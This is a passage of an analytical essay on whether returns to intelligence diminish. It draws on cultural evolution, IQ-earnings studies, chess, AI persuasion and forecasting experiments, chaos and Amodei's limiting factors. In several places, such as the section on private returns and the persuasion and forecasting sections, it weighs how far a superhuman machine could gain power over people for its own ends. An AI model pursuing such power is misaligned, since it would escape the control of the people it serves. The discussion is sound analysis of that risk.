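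The timing of human success is Henrich's best evidence. Fossils of *Homo sapiens* go back about 300,000 years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, when probably a few million people were alive. The population has since grown more than a thousandfold, and technology has changed beyond recognition, with no sign of a matching change in human brains. So for about 95% of our species' history, people with brains the size of ours were neither numerous nor technologically advanced. Neanderthals never became numerous, although Herculano-Houzel estimates that they had as many neurons as we do.

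An invented model shows how a fairly small difference in learning could have such large effects. Suppose each generation invents $i$ new skills and passes on a fraction $r$ of the skills it already had. The number of skills in the group eventually settles at

$$K=\frac{i}{1-r}$$

If each generation passes on half its skills, the group ends up with twice as many as one generation can invent. At 90% the group ends up with ten times as many, and at 99% a hundred times as many. If it loses nothing, its stock of skills keeps growing for as long as people keep inventing. A species that went from passing on 90% of its skills to passing on 99% would end up with ten times the skills, even if its members were no more inventive.

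Chimpanzees' test scores suggest that they are much worse than children at social learning, but a three-trial test can't measure how well a group would preserve its skills over centuries.

In this model, better transmission stops helping once a group retains almost all of its knowledge. From then on, knowledge grows faster only if there are more inventors or each invents more. If early humans crossed such a threshold, much of their advantage over chimpanzees came from a one-time gain.

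Defenders of individual intelligence can reasonably reply that chimpanzees have had as long as humans to accumulate a culture, yet theirs has stayed very limited, so whatever allows culture to accumulate must depend partly on brains. Hunter-gatherers had also settled every continent except Antarctica before farming began, which no other ape came close to doing. The long delay before farming may have been due more to the unstable ice age climate than to a lack of knowledge.

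The two explanations may be hard to separate cleanly, if they can be separated at all. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. In zoos with similar conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This fits the idea that animals with more opportunity to learn from each other also evolve to be better at learning alone. Social learning would then be one cause of individual intelligence as well as an alternative to it.

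### Can gains like these happen again?

Yudkowsky himself sets out the case for one-time gains. The more we credit humanity's achievements to its large population or to writing, the less is left to credit to better brains. He compares this to a portfolio of shares and bonds that returned 20% last year, where the better the shares did, the worse the bonds must have done. Perhaps humans are ahead mainly because so many of them share what they know, and because they once crossed a threshold that lets them grasp abstract subjects such as algebra. If so, we would have no reason to expect a similar gain from a brain better than a human one.

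The comparison with a portfolio is misleading, however, because the returns on shares and bonds add up, whereas intelligence and culture seem to multiply. A rectangle's area is its width times its height, so it makes no sense to ask how many square metres came from the width. Yudkowsky similarly writes that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from one brain to another, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. Conversely, the case of Burke and Wills shows that a human brain without the right knowledge can be nearly helpless.

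He then asks how far past the threshold humans are. We share knowledge slowly, through speech and writing, and a population that could copy complete skills from mind to mind would do much better, so we may be only 1% of the way across. He recognises that this wouldn't guarantee large gains from the other 99%. The first 1% might multiply a civilisation's achievements by more than all the rest, because it lets each generation build on the last instead of starting again. He cites the printing press as evidence against this. If being able to accumulate knowledge at all were what mattered, printing should have made only a modest difference, but the gains that followed it look larger to him than those from writing or speech.

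Yudkowsky thinks the case for a threshold in abstract thought is weaker. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so nothing smarter is possible. Yudkowsky replies that many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. They could in principle simulate von Neumann's brain by hand on an endless paper tape, but they still wouldn't understand linear algebra, and an immortal mouse could also carry out the simulation. Humans do seem able to grasp every future technology they have thought of so far, but this is weak evidence that they could grasp every possible technology, since they could hardly have thought of the ones they can't grasp.

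Yudkowsky is willing to believe that hominids crossed important thresholds, but he is "extremely skeptical" that no big ones remain. He points out that every improvement is in some sense a one-time gain, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet people have kept inventing things. This is a fair reply to the claim that the gains must stop at humans, but it doesn't show that the next gain would be anywhere near as large as the last. He also admits that records of past growth can hardly settle the matter.

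### An average without a slope

If we call the distance from chimpanzee to human one unit of intelligence, the average return over that range is the difference in power between them, which is very large. But $P(x)$ holds other circumstances equal, and humans also have far more accumulated knowledge and far greater numbers. Nearly all the gain counts as a return to intelligence if we treat these as results of intelligence, but the human's advantage could be quite small if we hold them fixed by comparing one chimpanzee with one untaught human in the same forest. Henrich and Yudkowsky could therefore agree on every fact about apes and humans and still disagree about the return to intelligence, because they would be describing different curves.

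The marginal return at the human end is even harder to estimate, because the size of the gap between chimpanzees and humans is compatible with many curves. Power may have risen steadily from ape to human. Or it may have risen almost all at once when groups stopped losing what they learned, in which case the curve could be nearly flat by the time it reaches modern humans. The curve could also be steeper for modern humans than at any earlier point, since cleverer inventors achieve more when they have more knowledge to build on.

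## What do differences among people show?

Two adults in the same country can use much the same tools, laws and accumulated knowledge, which a chimpanzee and a human can't. Comparing people therefore comes closer to holding other circumstances fixed than comparing species does, and it is the only direct way to estimate the marginal return to intelligence near the human level. If people with very high test scores achieved no more than people with fairly high ones, the curve relating intelligence to power would look flat near that level.

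Comparisons among people cover only a narrow range of intelligence. The average IQ score is 100, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, within one standard deviation of the average. IQ scores also only rank people. Someone with a score of 130 has done better than about 98% of people, but isn't 30% more intelligent than someone with a score of 100.

### Top earners in Sweden

Nearly all young Swedish men used to take a cognitive test when the army called them up. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, matched the scores of about 59,000 of them with their later wages. The men took the test at 18 or 19, and the wages cover 11 years around the age of 40, according to the study's description of its sample as quoted on the blog Wash Park Prophet (2023).

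Men with higher wages scored higher on average, but only up to wages of about €60,000 a year. Above that, average ability levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, which roughly one person in six reaches. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Occupational prestige followed a similar but weaker pattern. According to a summary by Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive abilities.

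Keuschnigg and colleagues point to family resources and luck. Rich parents can help their children get the best-paid jobs, and one lucky break early in a career can lead to others. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a blog post, compares the result with simulations that Denrell and Liu published in 2012. In one simulation, each success makes the next more likely, and the most successful agents are less skilled on average than the moderately successful ones. Moderately skilled agents are so common that the lucky ones outnumber the few exceptionally skilled agents among the most successful.

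The Swedish study groups men by wage and reports how able each group was. To estimate the return to intelligence, we need to group men by ability and see how much each group earned. An invented example shows how different the answers can be:

| | Able men | Exceptional men |
|---|---|---|
| Total number | 10,000 | 100 |
| Number with a high wage | 500 (5%) | 50 (50%) |
| Number with a top wage | 100 (1%) | 10 (10%) |

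Among men with a high wage and among those with a top wage, one in eleven is exceptional, so average ability is the same in both groups, which looks like a plateau. Yet an exceptional man is ten times as likely as an able one to get a top wage. The Swedish result is good evidence that a huge wage is a poor guide to how clever someone is, but weak evidence about how much being clever helps.

### Finland and Norway

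Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, found no plateau in similar Finnish data, whether grouping men by earnings or by test score. Men in the top 1% of earners had an average test score at the 80th percentile, 12 percentiles above the average for men at the 90th percentile of earnings, who were in turn 8 percentiles above men at the 80th. Men's average rank in earnings rose in an almost straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile of test scores, then slightly faster.

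He later worked with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg on a comparison with Norway, using data on more than 350,000 men from each country. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) quotes their summary, which reports that the curve is steepest at the top in both countries.

Terviö called the difference from Sweden "a mystery". One of his guesses is that the two countries draw the line between wages and capital income differently. This could matter a lot for top earners, since business owners can often take their income in forms other than wages. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, studied Swedish men who had taken the army's test and found that capital income rose about three times as steeply with ability, in proportional terms, as income from work. Wages therefore leave out part of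 what people gain from their intelligence, whether or not this explains the plateau.

However, a steeper curve for earnings doesn't prove that returns to intelligence increase, because pay can differ by much more than ability does. When one lawyer or singer can serve a very large market, someone slightly better than the rest can win most of the business and earn many times as much.

### The laureates Terman turned away

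In 1921 the psychologist Lewis Terman began selecting about 1,500 Californian children with very high IQs, whose careers he then followed. Clynes (2016), in *How to raise a genius*, recounts that the group produced only a few esteemed scientists, which disappointed Terman. Terman had also turned away two boys who later won Nobel prizes in physics, Luis Alvarez and William Shockley. Shockley, who co-invented the transistor, had an IQ of 129, which was too low for the study.

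Nobel prizes are too rare for Terman's group of 1,500 to show whether extra IQ stops mattering above a certain point. Suppose one child in a million wins a science Nobel, and a child with a very high IQ is 100 times as likely to win one. The group would still have had only about one chance in seven of including a laureate.

More surprisingly, two of the children he rejected later became laureates, which suggests that his test missed something important. The psychologist Julian Stanley suspected that a reliable test of mathematical reasoning would have identified them. But the score that ruled Shockley out was still in about the top 3%, so his case can't show that average intelligence is enough to win a Nobel Prize.

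### Differences within the top 1%

In 1972 Stanley tried such a test, giving 450 bright 12- to 14-year-olds from the Baltimore area the mathematics part of the SAT, a college admissions exam for 16- to 18-year-olds. This became the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has since followed about 5,000 people. The exam had to be hard because very able children get nearly everything right on a test for their own age, so their scores bunch at the top. The Swedish army's test had a similar problem, since its nine-point scale gave the same top score to anyone in roughly the top 4%.

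*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) tracked 1,586 people from the top 1% in ability for more than 25 years. The higher their maths score by age 13, the more likely they were to have a patent or a scientific publication. This held even among people whose highest degree was the same, so high scorers weren't just benefiting from more years of education.

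Outcomes differ greatly within the top 1% of ability. In the top quarter of that group, 13.2% held patents and 10.5% had incomes in the top 5%, compared with 4.8% for each in the bottom quarter. *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence*, a page by RIOT IQ, which sells intelligence tests, credits Lubinski with a similar result for doctorates, where the top quarter had about 3.6 times the odds of the bottom quarter.

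Clynes also describes a 2016 comparison of the top 1% with the top 0.01%. The first group earned advanced degrees at about 25 times the rate of the general population, while the second earned doctorates at about 50 times the rate. If the usual rate is 1%, the shares are about 25% and 50%. The average IQ is about 140 in the top 1% and 159 in the top 0.01%, so the first 40 IQ points above average add 24 percentage points and the next 19 add 25. Returns therefore increase when measured in percentage points, but they diminish when measured proportionally, because the first 40 IQ points multiply the chance of a doctorate by 25 and the next 19 only double it.

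Ability may not explain the whole difference, because a high score can also bring opportunities. Stanley and his successors helped gifted children skip school grades, and those who skipped a grade were 60% more likely to earn a doctorate or patent than similarly able children who didn't. Other influences could also have mattered a lot, since about 87% of the top quarter had no patent.

### Looking for a threshold

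Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, looked for a point, often put at an IQ of 100 or 120, beyond which ability stops helping or starts to do harm. They used four representative studies that followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, starting in 1957. People who scored higher in youth did better later in life on most occupational, educational, health and social outcomes.

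Most of these relationships were nearly straight lines, and some were almost flat. Allowing the lines to curve explained, on average, only another 0.1% of the differences between people. Brown and colleagues found no threshold and no drawback to higher ability.

This is strong evidence against a threshold at 120, but weaker evidence about the extremes, since only about 490 of the 48,558 people would be in the top 1% and about five in the top 0.01%. A straight-line relationship with IQ also doesn't establish constant returns to intelligence, because IQ points measure rank. If each step up in rank near the top takes a larger gain in real ability than the last, a straight line plotted against IQ would be a flattening curve plotted against intelligence.

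The Swedish plateau is compatible with all of this. Very able people can be much more likely than others to succeed even if most of the highest earners are moderately able people with luck or rich parents. Patents and publications may also depend more on ability than top salaries do.

### Private and social returns

Wages measure the *private* return to intelligence, which is what people gain from their own intelligence. The *social* return also includes what everyone else gains, and can be much larger. A chemist who invents a better fertiliser might earn a modest salary while millions of people eat better. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created.

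Pay sometimes exceeds what a worker contributes. Böhm's *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart* found that pay in Swedish finance surged while the workers' measured talent did not improve, on average or at the top. It concludes that the workers were capturing rising rents, which are earnings beyond what their skills would bring elsewhere.

The economist Garett Jones compared the private and social returns to intelligence. He estimates that one extra IQ point goes with about 1% more pay for an individual, while one extra point in a country's average IQ goes with about 6% more output per person. A ten-point difference would then go with about 10% more pay for an individual and nearly 80% more output per person for a country.

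Jones thinks that much of the gap comes from benefits to other people. He says that people with higher scores save more, cooperate more readily, tend to support better economic policies, and make fewer mistakes in jobs where one error can ruin a whole team's work. In his 2015 book *Hive Mind*, he warns that every such claim describes a general tendency with many exceptions.

His comparison of countries doesn't show what causes what. Rich countries have better food, health care and schools, all of which can raise test scores. Average scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, much too fast for genetic change to explain. Good government could raise both income and scores. North and South Korea were a single country until 1945, and the South is now more than ten times as rich per person, a gap that an earlier difference in intelligence can hardly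 explain. The data are also poor, since many national averages come from small or unrepresentative samples.

The sixfold gap therefore doesn't measure how much people's intelligence benefits others. Even if the private return were flat, the social return might not be. Estimating how much AI could add to the economy requires the social return. Whether a machine could overpower people depends on what it could achieve for its own ends, which is closer to the private return.

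### Who holds power?

Another argument for small returns is that if intelligence brought much power, we might expect the most intelligent people to be in charge. The most powerful people are seldom the cleverest, because power depends heavily on authority and trust. A president can also hire people cleverer than himself, so he gains less from being clever.

Very able people hold a disproportionate share of powerful positions. Clynes quotes the psychologist Jonathan Wai, who says that children in the top 1% on tests tend to become "our Fortune 500 CEOs and federal judges, senators and billionaires". But Wai sometimes infers ability from the university that people attended, and admission to a famous university also depends on family money.

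Even if the most intelligent people had a large advantage in gaining power, most powerful positions would still go to others. If someone in the top 1% of intelligence were 30 times as likely as anyone else to reach high office, about 77% of high officials would still come from the other 99% of people. So the return to intelligence could be steep even though most powerful people aren't exceptionally intelligent.

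The argument does show that, among people, authority and trust account for much larger differences in power than intelligence does. This is partly because people differ so little in intelligence. If everyone in a country had exactly the same intelligence, intelligence would explain none of the differences in power there, even if nobody could hold any power without it. Another reason is that authority varies enormously, since one person may command millions while most command nobody.

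A machine would also need authority or trust for many purposes. But records of human careers can't show how well a machine would do at gaining them if it were far better than any person at predicting and persuading people.

### From people to machines

Even if further research confirmed a plateau, with an IQ above 120 bringing no extra power, the total return up to the human level would be unchanged, and the average return from ape to human would still be very large.

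Even if returns to intelligence were flat within the human range, that wouldn't limit the total returns above the human level unless returns stayed flat there too. Studies of people can't show that they would, because no one studied is above the human range.

A plateau in the benefits of intelligence among people might not apply to machines, because all the people in these studies have one body, one lifetime and nearly the same brain. Even the most intelligent read one page at a time and have perhaps 50 working years, so no one could finish a project that needs 200 years of study by a single mind. If these shared limits explain such a plateau, more intelligence might still be very useful to a machine that could think faster or copy itself. If the limit is instead the time that experiments take, or other people's willingness to cooperate, a machine could face it too.

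The steep curves in Finland and Norway can't be extended to machines either. IQ scores are ranks among people, so the scale effectively ends at about 195, the score of the highest-ranked of eight billion people. A machine more intelligent than that person would have no IQ score, so even a straight line between IQ and success couldn't be used to predict its success.

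## How much is left to gain above the human level?

Some AI sceptics claim that people already perform about as well as any mind could, at least on the tasks that matter most. This is stronger than the claim that returns diminish, because it would leave machines little to gain however intelligent they became. How close people are to the limit varies greatly from task to task.

### Noughts and crosses, and chess

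Most adults play noughts and crosses perfectly, and perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. No machine, however intelligent, could do better against them than another adult could, so the total return to intelligence above the human level is zero in this game.

Chess has a ceiling too, since a perfect strategy exists even though nobody knows it, but people play well below it. The best human player, Magnus Carlsen, is rated about 2840, while the strongest chess programs are rated around 3600 on the lists that enthusiasts keep. With a gap that large, the weaker side should score about 1%, counting a draw as half a win. The comparison is rough, because the programs earn their ratings mainly by playing each other.

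The top chess programs are within a few dozen rating points of one another. They draw so many games from the normal starting position that tournament organisers make them start from lopsided ones. This suggests that they play almost perfectly, although shared blind spots could also explain the draws. Stockfish, the leading program, beats every human, yet it misjudges some positions that a beginner can understand, as *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* discusses.

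Chess handicaps also measure the gap. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, when computers first overtook the world champion in 1997, a handicap of one pawn was enough to give people the advantage again. The best programs can now give up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns. Gaining the third pawn is taking a little longer than gaining the first two did, so the programs' advantage may be starting to level off. That advantage must have a limit, since even a perfect player with only a king and a pawn would lose to a grandmaster with a full set of pieces.

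Mathematics seems more like chess than noughts and crosses. Noahpinion reports that an AI model recently disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years.

### Chollet's ball

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in March 2026 that intelligence has an upper limit. In posts that Noahpinion quotes, he calls it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and compares increasing it to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further work changes very little. Chollet thinks smart people aren't quite at the optimum. He expects machines to have other advantages, such as faster processing and perfect recall, but thinks people can mostly get these from external tools.

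Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at turning experience into skills, and efficiency can have an optimum. If an electric motor turns 95% of its electricity into motion, a perfect motor would get only about 5% more out of the same supply. But a train's motor can be far more powerful than a lift's without being any more efficient, because it uses more electricity. In the same way, a machine that learned no more efficiently than a person could become much more skilled by learning from much more experience, so Chollet's optimum doesn't limit how much skill a mind can have in total.

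Part of the disagreement is therefore about how to define intelligence. If it means the ability to learn, plan and solve problems, a machine that thinks faster and remembers more may well be more intelligent than a person, even if people are already close to the limit of intelligence as Chollet defines it.

His point about tools matters more. If a person with the right tools could do everything that a machine could, the machine would have no advantage over that person. The argument works for memory, since notebooks and databases help people remember. It works less well for chess, because a grandmaster using Stockfish can match it only by playing the moves it computes.

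### Irreducible error

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI can far outperform people, as it does in chess, on "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks". Many other tasks, they wrote, have a high "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the world, and people already perform close to the limit this sets. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan separates limits on computation from limits on knowledge and limits intrinsic to the task.

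Forecasting shows what irreducible error means. Suppose that an event has probability $p$, given everything that anyone could know in advance, and that a forecaster puts its probability at $f$. Score the forecast by its squared error, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average error is then

$$p(1-p)+(f-p)^2$$

A forecaster's average squared error is the sum of the variance of the outcome, which no forecaster can reduce, and the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. If the true probability is 70% and the forecaster says 60%, the average squared error is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. A forecaster who knew the true probability would score 0.21, which is less than 5% better.

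A gap this small can still be worth a lot. Suppose the first forecaster sells contracts that pay £1 if the event happens, and charges 60p, which he considers the fair price. Someone who knows the true probability can buy them and make an average profit of 10p on each, a return of 17%, for as long as the forecaster keeps selling. So even if people were close to the best possible accuracy, a machine that was slightly closer might still gain a lot of power at their expense.

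The irreducible part also depends on what the forecaster can find out. However well someone reasons, they can't guess better than chance whether a coin hidden under a cup is heads or tails, but they can lift the cup and look.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, lists both predictions among the claims that evidence has already falsified or soon will falsify.

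### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders. In the experiments on political opinions, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or human persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. The researchers assigned persuaders at random and didn't tell participants whether theirs was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

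The humans had several advantages. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten policies themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The selected laypeople were the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The canvassers came from a professional fundraising firm, and each had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

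| Human persuaders | Change in opinion due to humans (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last lead comes from a separate calculation within one experiment, so the two figures in that row don't add up to quite the same total as in the others.)

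The coaching took eight hours. Debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their results improved so little that the change could be due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each individual was. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI.

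These leads look small on a 100-point scale but larger on some other measures. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of humans. Four or five points could also decide a close referendum if a campaign could get enough voters to chat with its AI for 14 minutes.

The AI's advantage came largely from how fast it could write. It replied in less than a second with about 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at a debater's speed and length, it was about as persuasive as the best humans, the coached debaters. Both could have been close to the limit of how persuasive 50 words can be, but they could also have performed equally well while far below it.

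Speed seems to have mattered because it let the AI make more claims. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across the human and AI groups, the change in opinion rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of claims. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. If this pattern is causal, going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points, and adding another 4 would take about 114 claims. At the same number of words per claim, those would fill nearly 6,000 words and take about 25 minutes to read. People's time and attention would therefore soon limit the gains from writing more. A more intelligent machine might instead find better arguments, but we can't tell from this experiment how much that would add.

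In another experiment, participants talked to either an AI or a canvasser, then could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p.

Most of these effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

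These results are strong evidence that people are not close to the limit of persuasion, at least in text conversations between strangers. They don't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about getting people to act against their own interests. People give up nothing when they change an opinion in a survey, and very little when they give part of an unexpected pound to a respected charity. Friends, doctors and politicians might also do better than strangers, and rapport could matter more face to face.

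### Forecasting tournaments

AI has improved quickly at forecasting. On *ForecastBench* (2024), a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about future events, expert forecasters beat the best language model. In 2025 an AI finished in the top ten of the Summer Cup on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, according to a *Time* report quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). Metaculus (2026) announced in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead, and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027.

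AI may have caught up sooner than that. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute had suggested that AI was level with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records.

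Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) points out that "level" here means the institute couldn't statistically distinguish the two. Its author, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares tournaments to exhibition matches because they aren't strict head-to-head tests. Luck also plays some part in who wins any tournament. He thinks AI's main advantage is how much research it can do. In half an hour, a model can do research that would take him a week, and for one question Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

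None of this yet refutes Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully *better* than trained people, especially teams with simple tools. If people are already near the limit, AI should catch up with them and then stop. But AI would also tie with people if it were passing the human level on its way to something much higher, so we need to see whether it keeps improving. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters.

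Alexander was responding to Daniel Reeves, who thinks the limit may be close. Reeves co-wrote a 2010 study of sports and film box-office takings in which prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6%. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately make games hard to predict, with rules such as salary caps that keep teams evenly matched. On the sports questions, the markets' squared error was only 0.04 lower than guessing 50% every time would give. On Metaculus questions, most of them about geopolitics, the professionals' error was 0.13 lower than guessing would give, so people had already removed about three times as much uncertainty there as they could in sport.

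Alexander makes some rough guesses about how much is left. He uses a scale on which an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. He then supposes that the best possible AI would improve on people by as much as some earlier advance:

| Earlier advance | AI's highest score | AI's average forecast for an event that will happen, if a market says 50% |
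|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| Professional superforecasters to the best human team | 65 | 56% |
| Human chess champions to chess programs | 85 | 62% |

These are guesses by analogy, not measurements, but they show that a forecaster could be much better on a technical scale than the best people while sounding only slightly more confident about a typical question.

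The gap can look larger if we measure how far ahead someone can predict. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away.

Most tournament questions are about what will happen, but someone who wants power needs to know what would happen if they took a certain action. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a policy would affect crime. Experts there thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions. AI's success in tournaments is therefore limited evidence of how well it could plan.

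### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Even if the system follows exact laws, a tiny mistake about its present state eventually ruins the forecast. Suppose that the error doubles every $d$ days, starts at $e$, and makes the forecast useless when it reaches $E$. The forecast then lasts for

$$T=d\,\log_2\frac{E}{e}$$

days. Halving the initial error adds $d$ days. If $d$ is 2, measurements a thousand times as accurate add about 20 days, because a thousand is about ten doublings. Getting another 20 days takes measurements a million times as accurate as the original ones.

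This is logarithmic growth, so returns to accuracy diminish steeply, but the forecast can still become as long as we like. In real weather, returns diminish even more steeply, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster than errors in large storms. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving of the error added 2 days, the next 1 day, the next half a day and so on, all the halvings together would add only 4 days. Meteorologists generally put the limit for detailed weather forecasts at about two weeks. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* quotes the conclusion of Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist known for the "butterfly effect", that precise forecasting of the very distant future "would seem to be nonexistent".

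A superhuman machine might get more out of existing measurements or design better instruments, but it still couldn't predict the exact weather on a given day next year. If wars and elections are as sensitive to small accidents as the weather is, it couldn't predict them far in advance either. Nobody knows how sensitive they are, and some questions about the future, such as whether a technology is physically possible, hardly depend on small accidents.

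An agent can also be powerful without being able to predict far ahead. A driver can cross a country without knowing where any other car will be in an hour, because she watches the road and corrects her course. A machine that could observe and react quickly would often need only short forecasts. Chaos matters most for plans that nobody can adjust once they have begun.

### Accuracy and long tasks

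One argument for sharply diminishing returns, made on internet forums, is that each step from 90% to 99% to 99.9% accuracy is worth less than the one before. Suppose an insurer charges $100,000 for a policy that pays out $1 million. If each client has a 90% chance of never claiming, the insurer breaks even on average. If it can pick out clients with a 99% chance, it makes $90,000 per policy. At 99.9% it makes another $9,000, and at 99.99% another $900. Each step cuts the risk of a claim tenfold but adds only a tenth as much profit as the step before.

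The arithmetic is right, but the example has a low ceiling built into it, since no amount of accuracy can earn the insurer more than the $100,000 it charges. Tasks with many steps behave very differently. On the earlier assumptions that mistakes are independent and any one of them ruins the task, the chances of success are:

| Accuracy per step | 1 step | 10 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
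| 90% | 90% | 35% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 90% |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the chance of completing a one-step task, but 37 points for a thousand-step task. For a task of fixed length, the gains eventually shrink because the chance of success can't exceed 100%. The value of further accuracy therefore depends on whether there are longer tasks worth doing.

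The table also assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout the task, which it didn't in the running-sum test by Sinha and colleagues. Qwen3-32B did best among the models that had to add one number per turn without reasoning first, but it had less than a 50% chance of lasting 15 turns. With a constant 99.9% accuracy, it would have had about a 50% chance of lasting 693.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a record containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models handled a long record better, but earlier errors still caused new ones. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer stayed accurate even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, so constant accuracy may be a better assumption for such models.

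The table can also be too pessimistic, because in real work people often notice and fix their mistakes. A worker who gets 99% of steps right and fixes 95% of the mistakes leaves an error in one step in 2,000. That gives a 61% chance of completing a thousand steps, compared with 0.004% for someone who fixes nothing. Mistakes may also come in clusters. If a worker completely misunderstands one task in a hundred and does every other task perfectly, accuracy per step is still 99%, but the chance of completing a thousand-step task is also 99%.

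More intelligence can't prevent failures caused by pure chance. If every step of a thousand-step plan had a 1% chance of failing through bad luck, even a perfect planner with no way to recover from setbacks would succeed only 0.004% of the time. Recovery takes some skill at noticing problems and improvising, but it may also take spare time, money or equipment.

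## How far do other inputs limit what intelligence can achieve?

More intelligence may achieve little when another input is scarce. Dario Amodei illustrated this in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* with the example of an air force that has run out of planes, which gains little from hiring more pilots. Economists ask how much one more unit of labour, land or capital would add, given the amounts of the other inputs. Amodei proposed asking the same about intelligence, and working out which other inputs would limit what could be achieved if intelligence were plentiful.

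Suppose an air force has 100 planes, each of which takes one pilot. Each of the first 100 pilots puts another plane in the air, but the 101st adds nothing. The marginal return to pilots has then fallen to zero, even though the air force couldn't fly without them. If it buys another 50 planes, the 101st pilot becomes useful, so the ceiling on what pilots can add depends on the number of planes.

### Amodei's limits

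Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks building hardware and running experiments would take too long for this to transform the world within seconds or days. He finds it equally implausible that data and social factors already limit progress so much that superhuman intelligence would add very little, because he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would make much faster progress.

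He lists five things that could limit what intelligence achieves:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead.
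- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials all slow things down.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

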